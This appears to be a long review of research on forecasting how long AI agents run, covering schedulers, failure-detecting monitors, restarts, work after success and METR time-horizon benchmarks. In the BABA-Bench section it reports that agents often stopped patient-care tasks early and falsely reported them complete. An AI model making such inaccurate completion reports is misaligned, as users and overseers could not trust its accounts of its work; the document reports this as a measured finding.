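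*Presage* (Zhu, Fan and Zhu, 2026) predicts the remaining time itself. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how the lengths of an agent's successive stages depend on one another. If the first stages produce more text than expected, the network raises its estimates for the later ones. Compared with running requests in order of arrival, the scheduler reduced average completion time by 17.7% at one request per second and by 41.8% at four. The reduction was larger at four because order matters more when queues are long. Forecasting accounts for only part of these reductions, since the scheduler also favors agents whose models are already loaded. The full system reduced completion times by 10.4% to 97.1%, but it also chooses which agent and model handle each request.

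### Why a rough order is enough

The steady overestimate that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found in GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecasts would do no harm here, because it leaves the order unchanged.

Random errors do limited harm because rough forecasts often confuse jobs of similar length, which adds little waiting time, but rarely confuse very short jobs with very long ones. Suppose two jobs of lengths *p* and *q* are next in the queue, and *p* is shorter. They finish at *p* and *p* + *q* if the shorter job runs first, and at *q* and *p* + *q* if the longer one does. The wrong order therefore adds only *q* − *p* to the total waiting time and doesn't affect any other job. Running a 12-second job before a 10-second one adds 2 seconds, while running a 300-second job before it adds 290. This helps explain how a method that gets one pair in six wrong can come within 4% of the result with perfect knowledge.

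When a server can pause jobs, a forecast that gives a distribution of possible lengths can be more useful than a single estimate. Suppose one job takes either 1 minute or 100 minutes, with equal chance, and another always takes 20. The first job averages 50.5 minutes, so a server that ranks jobs by their averages runs the second one first, and the average completion time is 45.25 minutes. If the server instead runs the uncertain job for one minute and pauses it if it hasn't finished, the average falls to 40.75 minutes. The server can choose this order only if the forecast includes the chance of finishing within a minute. Agents suit this method because they can pause between calls, although keeping a paused agent's context ready takes up memory. Presage maintains such a distribution but uses only its averages to rank jobs.

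Someone who has started one agent and wants to know when it will finish needs a forecast in minutes or tokens, along with its full error, rather than a ranking of tasks by expected length.

### New tasks, new models and longer runs

All these models learn from runs that resemble the ones they will forecast. To test what happens when the runs differ, Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on nine kinds of office and assistant tasks and tested it on a tenth kind. Its error during the run was 47% larger than that of the agent's own forecast. With 10 tasks of the new kind added to the training data, its error was 9% smaller than the agent's, and with 20 it was 15% smaller. An agent's own forecast may therefore be better for the first few tasks of a new kind.

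Forecasting was harder for a new model. The researchers trained the system on runs from five models and used it to forecast how many more output tokens the sixth would produce. It did no better than the median of the sixth model's past runs, even with 20 of that model's tasks in the training data. Changing the harness reduced accuracy almost as much. A system trained on one harness and tested on the other did slightly worse than the constant guess before the run started. During the run it did only 4% better, compared with 25% when it was trained on runs from the harness it was tested on. Wen and colleagues' method also needs a new set of past runs for each new kind of job. A provider with millions of runs can collect these within hours of a model's release, but someone who runs a few agents a week may never have enough before the next model arrives.

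There is no evidence about how well these models forecast long runs. In one test, TokenCast trained on the shorter SWE-bench tasks and forecast the longest fifth. Its errors were at most 7.8% larger than when it trained on a random selection of tasks, which is encouraging. But runs on that benchmark were short. GPT-5.4's median run took 129 seconds and about 20 calls, and the harnesses stopped any run that reached two hours. The jobs in Chimera's tests had at most four stages.

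Runs of many hours also commonly use compaction and additional agents. The researchers had turned off compaction and, in one harness, additional agents. The rule for joining segments still works when compaction shortens the context, because the growth is then negative, but a forecaster would have to learn from examples when compaction happens and how much text remains. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $52 per attempt on the engineering tasks of OWE-Bench. At that price, collecting as many examples as TokenCast did would cost about $609,000, and much of the collection would be out of date when the next model came out.

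## Signals during a run that it will fail or is already done

Forecasts that a harness revises during a run, such as TokenCast's, estimate how much longer the run will take but not whether it will succeed. A harness could stop a run early if it detected that the run was failing or that the agent was still working after completing the task.

### Asking the agent

The simplest signal is the agent's own judgment, which *BAGEN* tests on recorded runs. An agent works on a task without a budget while the harness records every turn. The researchers then return to each turn except the last, show the same model the run up to that point and the amount used so far, and ask how much more it will need. The model must give a range or answer that the task is impossible. Because the questions come after the run, they don't add to the amount the run uses.

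Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, answered these questions in four environments: software problems from SWE-bench, questions that need several searches, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares), and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high at every stage of the runs. Models therefore still tend to underestimate after seeing part of a run, as Bai and colleagues found they do when forecasting token use before it starts. Models that solved more problems didn't always give better estimates. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved the most problems (71.9%), but its ranges contained the true remainder only 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2, which solved 57.8%.

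Agents also recognised failure late. On runs that failed, more than 70% of the answers were still ranges, rather than "impossible", after the agent had used 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved many tokens:

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | "Impossible" answers during successful runs |
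|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

These savings are surprisingly large given such late recognition, probably because a single answer of "impossible" stops a run, even if the agent would have given an optimistic answer again a turn later. They were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on the search questions, where runs end after a few turns anyway. The rule also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

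The token figures leave out the tokens used to question the model, although it has to process the run again for each question. They also cover only failed runs, so the saving on a user's whole bill would be smaller.

Training helped more with recognising failure than with the ranges. On Sokoban, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged whether a run would succeed in 25.5% of cases before training and in about 90% after training on examples. Raising the coverage of its ranges from 10.5% to 47% took further training by trial and error. Training on ranges 1,000 tokens wide pushed coverage above 90%, but the whole budget for a puzzle was only 2,500 tokens. Coverage also varied by environment, and the same model reached 78.5% for costs in the warehouse but 0% on SWE-bench, the environment closest to everyday agent work.

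### Monitors trained on past runs

A separate program can watch the run instead. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to recognise failing runs on SWE-bench Verified. This monitor, FailFast, reads the problem description, the agent's last eight steps and its latest edit. The researchers recorded 11 runs of each problem by Qwen3.6-27B and labelled every point in a run with the final outcome. They replayed the agent's commands to count how many of the relevant tests its code would have passed at each point, so that the monitor could also learn from partial progress.

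FailFast never stops a run in its first 20 steps. After that, it calculates a probability of failure from the number of steps taken and its estimates of the outcome and test progress. It stops the run once this probability has exceeded a threshold a set number of times. The researchers chose these settings to fit a false-alarm rate, the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops.

With a target of 5%, FailFast saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens for four different agents, although it was trained on runs from only one of them. A rule based only on step count saved 10.0% to 12.0% with the same target. More than half of FailFast's saving was therefore possible just by knowing that failing runs tend to be long.

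*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that checks a run every three steps, starting after step 5. At each check, five fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model read the step count and the agent's last three steps, and each estimates the probability that the run should be aborted. The harness stops the run as soon as the average estimate reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on separate runs so that it would stop at most 5% of the successful ones.

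They also derived a condition for when monitoring pays. Let *g* be the share of the running cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the running cost, and *r* the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. The cost per solved task then changes by the factor

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

which is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*. A large model can fail this condition even if it judges well. Claude Opus 5, reading the same excerpts from runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked failing runs better than StopLoss did. But its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs themselves, avoided 16.0% of their cost and stopped 4.3% of the successes, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

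The formula can also be used to compare the two monitors. In the last column, the figures for FailFast and the step count are in tokens and follow from the published savings and false alarms. Liang and colleagues report theirs in dollars. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software problems.

| Monitor | Agent and tasks | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
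|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count, 5% target | Qwen3.6-27B, Verified | 19.8% | 4.8% | −7% |
| FailFast, 5% target | Qwen3.6-27B, Verified | 30.5% | 4.8% | −16% |
| FailFast, 25% target | Qwen3.6-27B, Verified | 68.3% | 24.0% | −33% |
| StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| StopLoss | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
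| StopLoss | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

The actual false-alarm rate can differ from the one a user sets. With the same threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one set of tasks and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, where it reduced the number of solved problems from 144 to 104 out of 213. Successful runs on SWE-bench Pro were somewhat longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

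Cost per solved task can also make a monitor look better than it is, because the measure includes no loss from a missed repair beyond the cost of producing another one. GPT-5.6 Luna's 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified cost $28.44. By the figures above, StopLoss saved about $1.55 after its own costs but stopped three runs that would have succeeded, so it saved about 50 cents per lost repair. Anyone who values a repair at more than that would have been better off letting every run finish.

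*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops runs early to make benchmarks cheaper. It trains two sets of decision trees on other agents' runs of the same benchmark, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Their features include counts of edits, tests and errors, the text of the run, and how much the agent's work overlaps with the reference solution, if the benchmark publishes one. When either set's confidence passes a threshold, such as 95%, the harness stops the run and records the predicted result as the score.

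Across three benchmarks, this removed 13% to 26% of all steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were right. In a benchmark, a wrong prediction distorts a score but doesn't lose a user's work. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' measured success rates changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

Only the failure predictor would be useful for stopping ordinary runs that are going badly. Used alone on SWE-bench Verified, it removed 15.4% of steps and lowered success rates by 0.5 points, a much better tradeoff than FailFast's. But it was trained on other agents' attempts at the same 500 problems, so it could have learned which problems are hard, and a user with a new problem has no such attempts to train on.

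### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor might score well mainly by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen with the usual measure of accuracy, AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

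In their example, an agent attempts two problems ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run gives every attempt at the easier problem a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one a score of 0.9. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties that count half, so its AUROC is 0.90. But attempts at the same problem all get the same score, so its AUROC within each problem is 0.5.

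Large collections of runs make the problem worse, because more than 99.93% of the pairs come from different tasks or different agents. The researchers therefore calculated AUROC a second time, using only pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task:

| Predictor | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate, without seeing the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Features of the run after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
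| Features of the run after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

The first three rows come from runs by Llama 3 models. The EarlyEval rows come from a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which made its failures harder to recognise. Same-task AUROC based on features of that agent's runs stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, this AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Monitors may therefore become less useful as agents improve, though the models also differed in ways other than strength.

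Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same thing in 147,002 runs of software problems. They trained a monitor modelled on FailFast and applied it once a run's transcript reached 20,000 tokens. By then, 88% of the runs in their main collection had executed tests and a third had edited code. The monitor's same-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of known accuracy that could stop a run after five turns, to find how accurate a monitor must be to help solve more tasks with a fixed number of tokens. They added the monitors to a strategy that already preferred tasks likely to succeed with few tokens. A monitor helped only if its same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 when the token limit was 10 million, or 0.93 when it was 5 million. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

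Choosing which tasks to attempt, by contrast, helped a great deal. With 2 million tokens and 500 tasks, a strategy that started from another model's success rates solved 162 tasks, while attempting them in order solved 53. But the first strategy also used the average number of tokens each task took in past runs, which isn't available for a new task.

FailFast predates these studies, but its design partly addresses the objection. It was trained partly on pairs of a successful and a failed run on the same problem, matched by how far each had progressed. It also waits 20 steps, which gives it more evidence. When Wang and colleagues hid the recent steps, the share of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs that the monitor caught at a 15% false-alarm target fell from 58.1% to 44.9%. The recent steps are therefore useful, but they might still mainly reveal how hard the problem is. The savings Wang and colleagues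 report can't settle this question because they combine runs of different problems. The monitor that Srinivasan and colleagues adapted doesn't settle it either, since it learned only from final outcomes, not from test progress.

Recognising a hard task during a run is still useful. In the table above, predictors using features of the run scored 0.69 across tasks after five turns and 0.75 after 20, while a predictor using only the problem's text and the name of its software project scored 0.60 on the same runs. Watching the agent work is one way to learn that a task is too hard for it, and stopping then saves tokens whatever the reason for the expected failure. But the reason matters a great deal if the harness will retry the task.

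### Stopping and starting again

The theory of restarts assumes that a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. Repeated runs show that this is often false for software agents. In the collections that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, a statistic that equals 1 when all attempts at each task end the same way was between 0.71 and 0.82. If a monitor mostly picks out hard tasks, a restart will usually face the same difficulty with less money left.

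Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that the benefit of stopping and restarting runs depends on how often the new attempts succeed. If half of all runs would fail and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of both failing and successful runs, it stops 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded out of every 100. If none of the 50 new attempts succeeds, the overall success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If 80% succeed, the same monitor raises it by 35 points. Restarting breaks even when 10% of the new attempts succeed.

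Their own experiment, on 19 problems from a mathematics library, was too small to show whether restarting helps. An apparent gain of 2.3 points for one model came from a single failed run, and a second model lost 42.3 points.

In the larger study, Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if the harness had stopped agents early and spent the rest of a fixed budget on a new attempt. If the budget is 75,000 tokens and the harness decides after 20,000, the new attempt has 55,000 left. Restarts chosen by a monitor solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than the same number of random restarts. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting easy tasks. Choosing which runs of the same task to restart contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 percentage points. Letting the agent continue did better than either kind of restart, and used fewer tokens, in 216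 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold.

Restarts look better if the new attempt can reuse earlier work. RestartSmart, the second half of the system that Wang and colleagues built, gives the new run the stopped run's code changes but not its conversation. The agent can inspect, apply or ignore the changes. At a 25% false-alarm target, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing after the same alarms raised it to 66.8%. The code changes mainly helped runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, of which 27.5% failed after restarting from nothing and 8.8% failed after restarting with the changes.

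The improvement required 43.8% more tokens than letting every run finish, because each new attempt had a fresh budget. So a user who installs such a monitor to improve results should expect tasks to take longer and cost more on average.

### Working on after success

Agents also spend time on tasks they have already solved. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (*Termination Lag*, 2026) measured this by saving an agent's code changes after every step. After the run, they tested each distinct version with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw. Termination lag is the number of steps between the first version that passes and the end of the run.

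The main experiments used two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has problems in nine programming languages. The first three columns of numbers are medians for solved tasks, and the last two cover all runs that had a correct version at some point:

| Model and tasks | First correct step | Last step | Share of steps after success | First edit already correct | Ended with the repair broken |
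|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 48 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 95 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 54% | 48% | 8% |

Newer commercial models also keep working after they have succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, the median share of steps taken after success was 36% for GPT-6 Luna and 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5. By this standard, the run in which GPT-5.4 used 38% of its tokens after its checks had passed was not unusual. The share of input tokens used after success is probably higher than the share of steps, because later calls read a longer context. Laguna's context on SWE-bench Verified typically grew by 78% between the first correct version and the end of the run.

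Most of the extra steps were checks. Running and writing tests made up 48% to 63% of them, and reading files and searching the code made up another 15% to 29%. Agents seldom edited the program again, but those edits sometimes broke it. Laguna broke a correct repair in 39% of the Multilingual runs that had one, and restored it in all but 8%.

Some of this checking is useful, because the agent doesn't have the official tests and can learn whether its repair works only by testing it. The benchmark also counts a version as correct as soon as it passes those tests, while a careful programmer might look for faults they don't cover. If Qwen3-Coder always submitted its first edit, it would finish much sooner but solve about 36% of the Verified problems instead of 44%. The lag is therefore an upper limit on what a better stopping rule could save, and a rule that works without the official tests would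 save less.

### Stopping too soon

On other tasks, agents stop before the work is complete. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases of helping a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and ordering the walker. The agent has to work out whom to contact and what they need. It can take up to 150 actions and ends the case by calling a tool named "finish".

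Of 1,974 runs by fourteen models, 1,053 left required work undone. In 744 of those (71%), the agent called "finish" itself, while only 219 reached the action limit. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had started on the work, and many reported that it was complete. Of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, 32% were wrong. The rate ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though the people who classified the reports often disagreed at first.

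These runs might still have failed even if the agents had kept working longer. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a workable sequence of steps, the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The agents could carry out the steps but often didn't find out which ones were needed. An agent has no reason to continue if, for example, it doesn't know a supplier needs another form.

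An agent that can't see the test that decides whether it has succeeded may stop too late or too early. A cautious coding agent keeps working because it can always run another check. An agent handling a patient's case may stop early because the missing steps lie with an office it has never heard of, and nothing it has seen suggests that the work is incomplete.

### What this means for runtime

An agent's natural runtime therefore depends on both the work the task requires and when the agent treats the task as done. On SWE-bench Verified, Laguna typically had a correct repair 8 steps later than Qwen3-Coder, but its runs ended 47 steps later, so most of the difference arose after the problem was solved. The comparison is rough because the two agents didn't solve exactly the same problems, but a forecast based only on how hard the repairs were would have missed most of the difference.

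An agent's beliefs about whether it will succeed also affect how long it runs. Agents that still expect to succeed late in a hopeless run, as those in *BAGEN* did, keep working until they reach a limit. If an agent wrongly believes it has succeeded, it stops early, and the short run makes the task look easy in the records. A model trained on past runtimes will learn these habits along with the real differences between tasks. Runtime can even be unrelated to the work, as when an agent sleeps until a requested time is up.

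A user with a reliable test of success can remove part of this uncertainty by having the harness run the test after every edit and end the run when the test passes. In the core experiments on termination lag, this would have cut 35% to 60% of the steps from the median solved run and kept every repair that the agents later broke. The user would still have to forecast the time to the first correct version, and the test would never end a run on a task the agent can't solve.

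## Benchmarks: time horizons and human task length

Time-horizon benchmarks estimate whether an agent can solve a task. An agent's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. For example, an agent with a 10-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, though the agent itself may finish one in an hour. The best-known horizons come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

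### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the others, it relies mainly on estimates. Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

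The next step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human completion time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the agent's results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

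Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks that take people 2.5 hours, 50% of the 10-hour tasks and 20% of the 40-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so quadrupling the human time divides the odds by four. The curve with *h* = 10 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points, and the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours.

Real curves are usually shallower. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for the original tasks. With that slope, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the human time doubles. An agent with this slope and a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

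### From one hour to twelve

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), using 170 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's announcement of the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate.

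In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 155 of them from the first version, and estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis, gives 4.3 months (also about 131 days), with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the original rate, so a horizon measured for last year's model is a poor guide to this year's.

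By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the central figure literally. In a progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged task suite nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

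METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the designs useful.

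### Why the longest tasks are the weakest part

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain because few tasks were hard enough to show its limits. None took people more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the curve depended heavily on the formula and on results for shorter tasks.

METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons after replacing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

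A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of the public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. According to METR, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates, which are more common for long tasks, fall within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest are also likely to be there partly because their times are too high. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

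Other features of the human data affect time estimates for tasks of every length. The professionals hadn't worked on the projects before, so METR's times probably exceed those of people who know the code. But METR averages only successful attempts, and people who gave up might have needed longer.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

A user who needs more than an even chance of success has to know how the chance changes with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate falls exponentially:

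P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, its 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This would happen if a long task were a chain of short steps and any one failure ruined the task. The 80% horizon would then be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or 3.2 hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

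Measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's published corrections:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
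| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min |

Part of the gap comes from METR's method. A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered the first three 80% horizons. Noise in the human times also lowers the ratio. With METR's correction for this noise, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rises to between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on the formula. So for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, about 2 hours is a better guess for the 80% horizon than 3.2 hours.

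Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves, which contain an extra parameter *k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls over the course of a task if *k* is lower. All the models had values below 1, mostly around 0.6. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the three formulas give these chances of success:

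| Human time | METR's curve, average slope | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| 2.5 hours | 77% | 84% | 74% |
| 5 hours | 65% | 71% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 6% | 20% |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve are close over most of this range and fit the data about equally well, but they diverge at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. Neither curve gives a usable estimate for someone who needs 99% reliability.

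People's success rates fall even more slowly on long tasks, with a *k* of about 0.37. In his first essay, Ord observed that people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. He wrote that a constant rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours. The prediction should be 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought.

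The failure rate per hour estimated from average success rates can fall as tasks get longer, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose an agent never fails at half of all tasks and fails at the other half at a constant rate, with a half-life of one hour. Its average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and 56% on three-hour tasks. The failure rate per hour calculated from these averages falls from 25% to 17% to 10%, although the rate is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however well measured, can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

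Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative, and Zhao found no evidence in METR's runs that the rate falls within tasks. For some of the strongest models it even seemed to rise. But this reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao showed can be false. In his experiment, Qwen3-8B calculated a chain of numbers, each from the one before. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The task was much simpler than agent work, but an agent making a repair in a large project also has more to read at the start.

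*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, which doesn't involve steps. It treats the agent and the task like two chess players, with the task's length as a measure of its playing strength. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is METR's curve with β = 1. This version fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate.

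### What a horizon tells a user

Someone about to start a run can use these curves to turn an estimate of human time into a chance of success, but an error in the estimate carries over to the result. Suppose a user believes a task would take a person 5 hours. An agent with a 10-hour time horizon and the average slope would then have a 65% chance of success. If the true time is three times as long, the chance is 41%, and if it is a third as long, the chance is 83%. METR's own timed attempts are often off by that much.

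The chance of success is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows the agent's strengths may therefore make better predictions than the horizon alone would give.

Human time predicts AI success especially poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time in this range, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside it. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

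The task must also resemble METR's, most of which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its study of other fields excluded benchmarks on which human time hardly predicted success.

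*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores instead of using METR measurements, and the companies' work also differed in kind. But the large gap is a strong warning against applying a benchmark horizon to everyday work.

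METR also gives agents generous budgets because it wants to measure the best performance a model can reach. A user who sets a tighter limit on tokens or time should expect a lower success rate.

### Inferring human time from model results

Measuring human times is expensive, and many benchmarks don't have them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer them from how well models do. Their method, from educational testing, assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

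P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all three quantities from a table of which models solved which tasks. On METR's original tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty meant about 2.26 times as much human time. If a one-hour task has a difficulty of 1, a task with a difficulty of 3 should take a person about 5 hours.

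The researchers then applied this relation to other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges, 92.3% of the inferred times were within a factor of 2 of the time the first human team needed, but they explained only 45% of the variance. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times matched the experts' broad time bands better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. The two models' guesses for SWE-bench fell in a narrow range. Their guesses for Cybench put the tasks in roughly the right order but were consistently too high, much like agents' forecasts of their own runtimes.

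The 50% horizon doubled about every six months when calculated with inferred task times. This supports METR's finding of exponential growth, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the conversion into hours relies on METR's human completion times.

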